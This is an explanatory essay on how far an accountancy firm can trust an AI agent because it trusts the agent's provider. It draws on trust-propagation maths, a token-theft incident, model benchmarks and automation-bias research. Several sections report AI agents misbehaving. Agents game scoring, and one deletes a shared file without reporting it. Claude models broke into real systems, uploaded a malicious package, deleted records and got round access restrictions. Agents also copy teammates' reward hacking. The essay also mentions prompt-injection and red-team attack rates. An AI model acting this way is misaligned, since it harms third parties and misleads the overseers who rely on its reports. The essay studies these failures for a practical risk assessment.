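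Subjective logic can derive opinions from counts, so nobody at the firm has to come up with a number like 0.80 themselves. If you have seen p cases that support a statement and n that contradict it, your belief is p ÷ (p + n + 2), your disbelief is n ÷ (p + n + 2) and your uncertainty is 2 ÷ (p + n + 2). Seven successes and one failure, for example, give the opinion (0.70, 0.10, 0.20).

The firm has little evidence to support its own link in the chain. An opinion of (0.80, 0.05, 0.15) is roughly what it would hold after seeing the provider recommend eleven good agents and one bad one. But this is the first agent the provider has offered it, so its opinion of the provider as a judge of agents should be (0, 0, 1). The discounting rule then gives (0, 0, 1) for the agent too, whatever the provider thinks of it. The provider's record in other work may justify some trust in its judgment of agents,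 but only a limited amount, even if that record is perfect.

The choice of 2 in these formulas is somewhat arbitrary. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) shows that any positive number would satisfy the same basic requirements. With 10 instead, seven successes and one failure would give a belief of only 0.39. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a success, such as whether a polite reminder to a client who had already paid is one.

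The calculation is more useful for testing an argument than for producing a score. If the firm thinks its belief in the provider as a judge could reasonably be from 0.6 to 0.9, its belief in the agent is between 0.42 and 0.63. Even without a more exact figure, the partner can see that this is a weak basis for giving the agent unrestricted access to the payroll.

### Counting one test several times

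The accountants may hear about the agent from several people. Subjective logic combines those people's opinions by adding up the evidence behind them, so each new source reduces the uncertainty. Adding up the evidence is right only if the sources are independent.

The ten resellers and consultants described earlier all recommend an agent after reading the same white paper. If the firm trusts each of them as much as it trusts the provider, and each repeats the provider's opinion, one recommendation gives the firm an opinion of (0.56, 0.08, 0.36). If the firm combines all ten as though they were independent, it gets about (0.83, 0.12, 0.05). It is then much more certain about the agent than the provider is, even though the provider ran the only test and had an uncertainty of 0.20.

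The usual remedy is to rearrange the calculation so that each link appears only once. In a complicated network, this may require deleting some links, normally the most uncertain ones, which loses information. In *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic*, Jøsang and Bhuiyan propose a method that splits links instead of deleting them.

Škorić and colleagues think the discounting rule itself is at fault. In their example, Bob experiments with chocolate on Monday and again on Tuesday, and tells Alice his conclusions about its medicinal qualities. She could discount each day's opinion and then combine them, or combine them and then discount the result. The order shouldn't matter, but with their numbers the uncertainty is 0.345 one way and 0.449 the other. The standard rule mixes Alice's evidence about Bob into her evidence about chocolate, so if she discounts each day's opinion separately,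 she counts her evidence about Bob twice.

Their alternative, evidence-based subjective logic, discounts by passing on a fraction of the evidence. If the firm accepts 80% of the provider's evidence, seven successes and one failure become 5.6 successes and 0.8 failures, which gives an opinion of about 0.67 belief, 0.10 disbelief and 0.24 uncertainty. The order of the steps then makes no difference. They leave open how a customer should choose the fraction.

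They also object that the standard rule can discard almost all of a large body of evidence. Suppose the provider has tested the agent on 8,000 reminders, with 7,000 successes and 1,000 failures. After standard discounting, the firm's opinion is equivalent to only about seven successes and one failure. The evidence-based rule would leave it with 5,600 successes and 800 failures.

For this firm, however, the standard rule may be more accurate. If the accountants doubt that the provider knows how to test an agent, repeating the test thousands of times won't reassure them, because every run would share the same flaw. Under the evidence-based rule, a large enough test would outweigh nearly any doubt about the tester. Even if the firm accepted only 5% of the provider's evidence, it would still have 400 results and almost no uncertainty.

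No formula can detect that ten recommendations come from one white paper. The evidence-based rule also requires independent evidence, so somebody has to ask the consultants how they know what they say. That may get harder as agents start to consult one another. In tests described in Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), a single source passed for several independent ones.

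### What distrust should do

Researchers disagree about what a customer should conclude from a recommendation by someone it distrusts. Under the standard rule, disbelief in the provider becomes uncertainty about the agent. A customer that is certain its provider is an incompetent judge ends up completely uncertain about the agent, (0, 0, 1), whether the provider praises the agent or condemns it. This seems right for an incompetent judge, whose praise is no evidence that the agent is bad.

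Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013), in *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, argue that distrust should carry over when the source is completely certain of what it reports. In their example, a military analyst receives a report from a sensor with a history of random failures. If the sensor is completely certain, the analyst's opinion of the report should exactly match the analyst's opinion of the sensor. So if the provider were certain that its agent was good, the firm's opinion of the agent should be (0.80, 0.05, 0.15), the same as its opinion of the provider. The standard rule gives (0.80, 0, 0.20).

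They measured how close each rule came to a known truth. On expected values, their family of rules did about as well as the standard ones, and significantly better in one case. On whole opinions, their rules came closer than the standard ones in all cases but one. The choice of rule therefore seems to affect how uncertain a customer should be more than what the customer should expect.

Another approach treats a distrusted source's opinion as evidence for the opposite. *Clarifying Trust in Social Internet of Things* (Lin and Dong, 2017), which is about networks of connected devices, represents trust as a single score from 0 to 1. It multiplies the two trust scores in a chain, as older models do, and then adds the product of the two distrust scores. If the firm's trust in the provider is 0.8 and the provider's trust in the agent is 0.7, the result is 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.62. But if both trust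 scores are 0.1, the result is 0.82, so the firm would trust the agent because the firm distrusts the provider and the provider distrusts the agent.

This could make sense with a consistent liar, such as a rival that disparages every good competing product, but not with a poor judge, whose mistakes are unpredictable. Lin and Dong avoid the absurd result by applying the formula only when both scores are fairly high. The extra term then adds only a little trust, based on the chance that two mistakes cancel out, and a cautious customer should probably leave it out.

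Falcone and Castelfranchi criticise Jøsang's work for a similar reason. They quote a passage that interprets disbelief in a recommender as thinking that the recommender consistently says the opposite of what it believes. They object that this covers only insincerity, and that a sincere recommender may not know how to judge the task. A defender of subjective logic can reply that the customer is free to also count incompetence when forming its opinion of the recommender.

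### Matching the evidence to the task

Trust earned in one setting may not apply in another. In *Context-dependent Trust Decisions with Subjective Logic*, Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013) give the example of a mechanic whom you trust with your car but not with heart surgery. They suggest forming a separate opinion about whether your trust applies in the new setting, then combining it with your original trust. If you are sure that your trust applies, it stays the same, and if you have no idea, you should be completely uncertain. The new setting can never raise your belief above its original level.

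The partner's mistake is to trust the agent without asking whether the provider is a good judge of agents. The firm may have an excellent opinion of its provider after ten years of using its email, but that is a reason to trust the agent only if the firm has some reason to think that running email well shows how well the provider judges agents.

Lin and Dong use a more detailed method to decide what trust carries over, dividing each task into characteristics. If Bob's phone has given Alice good location data and images, she can infer that it will probably be good at reporting live traffic, which needs both, even if she has never used it for that.

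They describe a conservative and an aggressive way to apply this to a chain. The conservative version lets trust pass only if every link has experience of every characteristic of the new task. The aggressive version lets different sources vouch for different characteristics, as long as together they cover the whole task. It finds more candidates to trust, but takes more searching and communication.

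To chase clients for an accountancy firm, an agent has to find out who hasn't sent their papers, choose the right address, notice agreed extensions and write politely. The provider may have good evidence about the agent's writing, and another firm may be able to vouch for how well it picks addresses. But if nobody has seen it deal with an extension agreed with a client by phone, the first firm can't infer from this evidence that the agent can chase clients. The firm can still let it draft reminders to a list of clients that an employee has already checked.

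Lin and Dong's method takes a weighted average, so strength in one characteristic can make up for weakness in another. This is a problem when a task needs every part to go right. Suppose the agent scores 0.99 for writing, 0.99 for finding addresses and 0.60 for noticing extensions. With equal weights, the average is 0.86. But a well-written reminder sent to the right address is still a mistake if the client has an extension until June. If all three parts have to go right and they fail independently, the chance of a correct reminder is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.60, or about 0.59.

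### Access passes along even when trust doesn't

The firm can decide how much of its trust in the provider to extend to the agent. But if the provider can share its access to the firm's files with the agent, the firm may not notice that it needs to decide about access too. Similarly, if an office manager gives a cleaner a key and the cleaner lends it to a cousin, the cousin can open the door even if the manager doesn't trust him.

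Christianson points out that if Alice relies on Bob to do something and Bob relies on Carol to do it, Alice relies on Carol whether she knows it or not. So the accountants rely on the model developer and the plugin makers too.

Security specialists sometimes use "trust" to mean access, which adds to the confusion. A slide from Columbia University's *Transitive Trust* states that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C, and adds that A often doesn't know this. It gives single sign-on, where one login opens many services, as the modern name for the arrangement. This accurately describes what a computer will allow, and such a chain is only as secure as its least secure member. But the chain doesn't give A any reason to consider C trustworthy.

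Contracts partly fill the gap. McLaughlin and colleagues list what each party to a single login must trust the others to do. For example, the user must trust the company that checks the login to protect their privacy, and the service must trust that company to identify people correctly. When the service and that company have a formal agreement, the user's trust in the service rests largely on that agreement, which the user has probably never read.

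Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, owned Drift, an AI chat tool that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these businesses had connected Drift to their customer databases at Salesforce using access tokens, which let one program use another without a password. Thieves obtained Drift's tokens and, between 8 and 18 August 2025, used them to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Google, whose security researchers investigated, estimated that the thefts might have affected more than 700 organisations. Several security companies were affected, including Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler.

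The AI chat tool hadn't misbehaved, and Salesforce said that the thieves hadn't exploited any flaw in its platform. Salesforce's systems accepted the thieves' requests because the tokens were valid. A company could have been right to trust Salesforce, and right about how well Drift talked to website visitors, and still have lost its data. The theft also affected some companies' customers. For example, the thieves copied the text of messages that Cloudflare's customers had sent to its support team. Cloudflare told those customers that it was responsible for the tools it chose.

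Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August. Okta, which sells login software, had already protected its Salesforce account in a simpler way, by accepting tokens only from approved internet addresses. Okta reported that somebody had tried a stolen token on the account and failed because of this restriction. It worked without anyone at Okta having to judge whether Drift was trustworthy.

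If the accountancy partner stops trusting a plugin, the plugin can still read the client files until the administrator disconnects it. The administrator could start by listing everything with access to those files and removing anything nobody remembers installing.

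## How much does a provider's record tell us about its agent?

The accountancy partner can drop the argument about the provider's judgement and point instead to its record of ten years without a leaked file. That record is inductive evidence, meaning evidence from past cases about new ones, and such evidence is strongest when the new cases resemble the old. Ten years of delivered email are excellent evidence that tomorrow's email will arrive, but they support relying on the agent only to the extent that it has things in common with the email service.

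A provider's platform and its AI agent mostly share the company behind them, including its servers, security team, engineers' habits and treatment of customers when something goes wrong.

### What carries over from email

A provider's record on data protection probably carries over to its agent best. If the agent works on files that stay on the same servers, under the same encryption and the same contract, the provider's ten clean years are directly relevant. They are less relevant to the new ways an agent can leak data, such as attaching the wrong client's accounts to a correctly addressed email, which encryption doesn't prevent.

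A provider that has always patched security holes within days will probably patch the code that connects its agent to a calendar just as quickly. It can't patch the model in the same way, because there may be no faulty line to correct. If the provider has a record of admitting faults, that should carry over to its agent too, but only for faults it knows about. Users notice an email outage within minutes, but perhaps nobody will notice that the agent sent a reminder to the wrong person.

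A provider's record with email doesn't show how its software handles unfamiliar instructions, because an email program never has to work out what "chase the usual lot" means. Years of blocking malicious attachments are no evidence that the provider's agent will resist prompt injection. The record doesn't cover long tasks either. Delivering an email doesn't get harder as more are sent, but an agent often works on the results of its own earlier steps, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

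### The most that care can achieve

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much a provider's record could raise our confidence in its agent. It assumes that ten clean years are evidence that the provider is careful, and that a careful provider is more likely to have a good agent.

Suppose a careful provider has a 95% chance of avoiding a leak in any given year, and a careless provider has a 70% chance. The chance of ten clean years in a row is about 60% for the careful provider and 3% for the careless one. A firm that initially thought its provider was equally likely to be either kind should, after ten clean years, be about 95% confident that it is careful.

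Suppose also that an agent is fit for the firm's purpose with probability 0.7 if its provider is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. If c is the firm's confidence that the provider is careful, then:

P(fit) = 0.7 × c + 0.4 × (1 − c) = 0.4 + 0.3 × c

The probability that the agent is fit is 0.55 when c is 0.5 and 0.685 when c is 0.95, so ten years of good service have raised it by 13.5 percentage points. Ten more clean years would raise it to 0.699, and certainty that the provider is careful would raise it to 0.7. The 0.7 limit applies even when the firm has no doubt about the provider, unlike the limit in subjective logic, where doubt about the provider restricts what the firm can learn from it. Only evidence about the agent itself, such as a trial on the firm's own files, can raise the probability above 0.7.

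The ceiling depends on how strongly care affects the result. The table shows the same calculation for a question where care largely determines the result and for one where it has little effect.

| What the firm wants to know | If careful | If careless | c = 0.5 | c = 0.95 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will our files stay private? | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Is the agent fit for our purpose? | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.685 | 0.70 |
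| Will it always pick the right Mr Hughes? | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.548 | 0.55 |

Companies have known for decades how to keep files private, and those that make the effort mostly succeed. But whether an agent picks the right Mr Hughes from a firm's client list depends heavily on the state of that list, so the firm can learn almost nothing about this from the provider's record.

The partner could object that 0.7 is too low, because a careful provider wouldn't release an unfit agent. If the figure were 0.95, the same record would bring the firm's estimate to about 0.92, and the partner would have a good case for many uses. So the disagreement is about how reliably careful companies produce well-behaved agents.

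### One company, very different models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, suggests that models from the same company can behave very differently, so the company's care alone does not determine how each one behaves. One of the tracker's benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

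*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent counted as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached its goal in a way that defeated the purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

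The two Google figures exaggerate the usual variation because they compare a new model with an older one from Google's faster and cheaper line. But the Gemini 4 models alone ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and Gray Swan's reports on Neon (8.0%) and Hydrogen (18.6%) are dated six days apart. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. A provider that switched between these models could give its customers a noticeably different agent under the same name. Running an agent for millions of people is expensive, so a provider may well be tempted to use a cheaper model.

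These estimates are rough, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If each of the 25 scenarios was repeated five times, there would be 125 runs, and the best score, 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, would reflect a single run. Small differences between the leading models therefore mean little, though an error of that size couldn't explain the gap between 8.0% and 62.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents customers from checking how closely the items resemble office work. It pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and sells private evaluations to AI developers. It also ranks models, not finished office products, which may have approval prompts that would stop some of the cheating.

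The company behind a model still matters. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found much less variation within one company when it looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, three OpenAI models cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of 475 runs each, and chance could explain differences that small. The Decoder quotes AISI as saying that cheating is "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model".

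So a developer's care probably has a large effect on how often its models cheat. This helps the partner less than it might seem to, because what matters is the care put into the particular model, often by a developer other than the firm's provider.

A good result on one test is also weak evidence of a good result on another. Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, while attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time. A firm whose agent reads mail from strangers might reasonably care more about this ranking than about the one for cheating. Gray Swan (2025) ran an earlier competition with AISI, in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave and succeeded 62,000 times. That is only about 3.4% of attempts, but an attacker can send more emails with almost no effort.

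The same model can behave very differently when it works with other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and when the teammate's cheat was labelled "accepted", 94% of them cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A provider could therefore test its agent alone, report the result honestly and still mislead a customer whose agent works with several others.

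### Incidents at a company known for safety work

Anthropic is known for its safety research, so its 2026 incident reports help to show how much a careful developer can guarantee.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the models were online because of what Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes as a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

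In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. In its written reasoning, the model correctly identified the company as real but assumed that the exercise covered it. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. This second incident is perhaps more worrying for a firm with two clients called Hughes.

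Anthropic's tests before release hadn't shown that its models could misbehave this badly. When it later searched their training for why Mythos 5 explained away evidence of being online, it found no single root cause. In its simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but if a company this expert can be surprised by its own models, a 0.95 chance that a careful company's agent will be fit for purpose looks too high.

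The incidents are weaker evidence about office work. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on released products, and their task was to break into something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It also found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

A second report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes milder behaviour in more familiar settings. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. According to a Korean summary by the developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026), the cases described in detail came from tasks such as searching the web, filling in forms and collecting data. In most of them,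 Claude couldn't finish the task as given and found a way round the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring.

Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions might have prevented some of these failures, but acknowledges that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, such as the partner's request about the year-end papers. If the agent can't find a client's current address, the firm would presumably want it to stop and ask rather than try the address of the client's former business partner.

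### What prompt disclosure shows

These reports are good evidence about Anthropic as a company. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents it had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It found the fourth in August, among transcripts that the first search had missed, and then widened the search to about 481 million. It notified everyone affected and gave METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out the changes the company was making. In September, Anthropic conceded that its July account had relied too much on the models' statements that they were in a simulation. A company that corrects itself in public will probably tell its customers about the next fault.

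However, even an honest company can disclose a fault only after finding it. The fourth incident happened in January, about seven months before Anthropic discovered it. In that time, an agent with a similar undiscovered fault could send an accountancy firm's clients many wrong reminders.

An honest report of a failure should often make a customer think better of the developer but worse of its agent. Suppose a customer is 80% confident that a developer is careful, and uses the earlier figures for the chance that the agent is fit: 0.7 if the developer is careful and 0.4 if it isn't. The overall chance that the agent is fit is then 0.64. After reading a frank report of a serious failure, the customer might raise its confidence in the developer to 90% but lower the 0.7 to 0.6, which reduces the overall chance to 0.58. The more closely the failure resembles the customer's own use, the more the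 customer should lower the 0.7. For an accountancy firm, the form that Claude shouldn't have submitted probably matters more than the hacking tests.

Customers shouldn't prefer a company just because it has disclosed no incidents, since a company that never searches its logs will have none to report. Asking the models about their behavior is a poor substitute for searching the logs, because UK AISI found that they didn't consistently acknowledge attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

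### Errors in long tasks

The partner might still expect a company with a long record in office software to supply an agent that is good with documents. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested how well the models underlying such agents handle documents. They gave 19 models long series of editing jobs in 52 professional fields, using 310 sets of real documents.

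To avoid having to write a correct answer for every job, they chose edits that a model could reverse. In the accounting example, a model had to split a non-profit organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger. The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each field, so that meaning counted and wording didn't. In a recipe, for instance, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, while changing it to 0.2 kg makes no difference. Each test consisted of ten round trips, or 20 jobs, and the score shows how closely the final document matched the original. These are the average scores for six of the models:

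| Model | After 2 jobs | After 10 jobs | After 20 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0% | 47.5% | 35.8% |

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two jobs but were nearly 16 points apart after 20. A provider's short demonstration is therefore a poor guide to performance on a long task, even when it uses the same model the customer will get. The two Google models finished 45 points apart, so the developer's name was again not enough to predict the result.

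ITPro's *LLMs are unreliable delegates* reports that models sometimes worked perfectly and at other times lost a lot of content at once. Stronger models were no better at avoiding small errors, but their serious failures came later and less often. An accountant who checks the agent's first five edits and finds no errors may still miss a later edit that deletes a page of the ledger.

Laban and colleagues counted a model as ready for a field if it scored at least 98% after 20 jobs. Of the 19 models, 17 were ready for Python programming, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready for only 11 of the 52 fields. Models tended to do worse on ordinary prose and on specialised documents such as earnings statements. So a company's success with coding agents is weak evidence that its agent can keep a client's books.

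The paper warns against taking the absolute scores out of context. No person corrected a document between jobs, as an employee might. In the main test, the models wrote out each edited document in full, whereas an agent with editing tools could change just one line. Four of the models repeated the work with such tools and did about 6 points worse on average, but the tools were basic, and a commercial agent may use better ones. Newer models have also replaced the leading ones in the test and probably score higher, given that OpenAI's models had already improved from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4.

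Microsoft has sold word processors for more than forty years, and nobody could have predicted these scores from how well Word saves a file.

### When the record is good enough

The accountants should still use the provider's record, because they already know it and it is hard to fake. A company can buy flattering reviews for a month, but it can't easily pretend to have kept the email running for ten years. A real record is a little less conclusive than the 60% and 3% in the example, since some leaks go unnoticed and the engineers who built the email service may have left.

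A provider's bad record can be enough reason to reject its agent. An agent that works on client files needs secure storage as well as good judgement, so a firm can rule out a provider that has leaked files and hidden the leak, however clever its agent is.

A good record can be enough to justify using an agent when mistakes are cheap. Suppose a fit agent would save the firm £100 a month, and an unfit one would cost it £150 a month in corrections. If the chance that the agent is fit is 0.55, using it loses the firm £12.50 a month on average. At 0.685, the firm gains about £21. But if an unfit agent would cost £1,000 a month, the firm would lose about £247 a month on average at 0.685, and £230 even at the ceiling of 0.7.

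With these probabilities, a provider's ten good years change the firm's decision only when an unfit agent would cost between about 1.2 and 2.2 times what a fit one would save. If it would cost less, the firm could reasonably try an agent from a provider it knew nothing about. If it would cost more than about 2.3 times as much, no provider's record could be long enough to justify trying its agent.

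Many agent mistakes seem to cause little lasting harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents users reported in public posts. About 79% caused no real damage or a loss the user could recover, while 121 caused severe or irreversible harm. Nobody has verified the reports, an AI model sorted them, and they don't show how often agents worked properly. People may also be less likely to post about trivial mistakes, so the true share of minor ones may be higher.

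So the firm can reasonably let the agent find files or draft reminders for an employee to read, largely because it has a good provider. But the firm should take any misbehaviour in those small jobs seriously. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the view that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about how a model may behave when the stakes are higher. Faisal cites research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If the agent invents a phone call to justify a reminder, the employee can easily delete the draft, but the firm should keep the agent away from its client records, whatever the provider's track record with email.

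## What happens to checking once an agent is trusted?

The firm's cautious plan is for the agent to draft reminders and for an employee to read them before they go out. This works only as long as the employee reads them. People can stop paying attention to things they approve repeatedly, such as cookie notices, and psychologists have studied this problem since automation took over much of the work in cockpits and control rooms.

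Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes call for. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output when making a decision, even when other evidence contradicts it. An accountant who never opens the Sent folder may be complacent. She shows automation bias if she marks a client's papers as missing because the agent's list does, even though they are on her desk.

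*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm, from errors of commission, where someone follows a system's wrong directions. One of its cases is the UK Post Office, where managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the accounting software was wrong. The software, which contained no AI, was faulty, and its figures led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters.

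### The 1993 experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation makes people worse at noticing its failures. In a flight simulation on a personal computer, participants had to keep a moving target centred and manage the fuel in several tanks while an automated routine monitored a set of gauges and dealt with malfunctions. Participants were supposed to notice and fix any malfunction the routine missed.

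In the main experiment, 24 people did this for four 30-minute sessions. For some, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the others, it switched between those levels every ten minutes. People whose routine kept switching caught 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33% for those whose routine stayed constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

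Another 16 people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly everything however the reliability varied. This fits with a 1989 study for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, which tested for the same effect in a simulated air traffic control task and didn't find it. In that task, people monitored for aircraft conflicts with a computer's help.

The accountants have other work to do while the agent runs, so they are more like the people with three tasks. Their provider also prides itself on consistency, which is normally a virtue, but people seem to stop looking when a system is consistent. The comparison isn't exact, because the simulated routine missed at least two malfunctions every ten minutes, whereas an office agent may go for days without an error. Rare things are harder to spot. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images for tools missed 7%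 of targets when targets appeared in half of the images and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

### Attention and expertise

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for people's attention. Both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

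They explain both problems mainly by attention. People shift their attention away from whatever usually goes right, which is usually sensible but can make them miss a failure. They can even look straight at contradictory evidence without taking it in. So the firm can't solve either problem by giving the checking to its most senior accountant, who probably has the most other things to do, or by emailing everyone to be careful.

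*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes three qualities that trust in a system should have. It should be well calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can do. It should also have resolution, meaning that it rises and falls with real differences in capability, and specificity, meaning that it attaches to a particular function at a particular time. When a customer trusts an agent because they trust its provider, that trust tends to lack resolution and specificity. The partner's confidence is the same whether the agent is finding a file or emailing a client, and it won't change when the provider swaps the model.

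### Professionals given wrong advice

Research on AI advice has found large effects in medicine. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly:

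| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the best group still lost nearly half its accuracy. These figures may exaggerate what happens in a hospital, because the radiologists weren't treating real patients and a real product that was wrong 12 times in 40 probably wouldn't stay in use for long. They still show how quickly people can come to rely on a new system.

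Knowing about AI isn't much protection against its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Each diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. Half the physicians got advice without errors, and the rest got advice into which the researchers had put serious mistakes in three of the six cases. The physicians who got flawed advice averaged 73% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

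*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy below what people achieved alone. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its answer is hard to verify. A firm's staff may therefore be more likely to accept an agent's claim that a client agreed to an extension by phone, because the call is hard to check.

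One trial in real clinics suggests the opposite. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared specialists' notes on patients who had first talked to a chatbot with notes on patients who hadn't. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, so the doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the researchers didn't plant any mistakes, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have caught one.

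### How people answer an agent's requests

Unlike a diagnostic aid, an agent requests permission to act, often many times an hour, and the person it interrupts is usually in the middle of another job.

People say they want an agent to ask before acting, at least for some tasks. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students give five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. For finding a payment deadline, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission, average trust ranged from 3.80 to 3.95, and the average wish for approval ranged from 2.40 to 2.85. For emailing a professor, average trust was lower, at 3.10, and the wish for approval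 was higher, at 4.65.

The agent had sent the email without showing it to anyone, and all 20 students mentioned this as a concern. Most thought the email was fine. One had told the agent to send it and still expected it to stop for a final look. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". Checking the assignment had higher stakes but bothered the students less, so the researchers suggest the problem was that others would see the email and nobody could undo sending it. The two tasks differed in other ways too, so the study can't establish which difference mattered.

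The students therefore made the distinctions that Lee and See recommend. But each session lasted about 45 minutes, which is too short to show whether the students would still read the emails after a month of being asked.

People with more experience report mixed habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about agents' permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

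Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little about how carefully users check. Better evidence comes from a test with 1,053 paid testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

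The testers had nothing to lose in somebody else's test environment, so they may have been less careful than people guarding their own files, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% might partly reflect who was reviewing the requests, if people who approve everything also get through more of them. Anthropic was also justifying a decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to publish numbers that made human review look bad. But even a catch rate several times higher would be poor.

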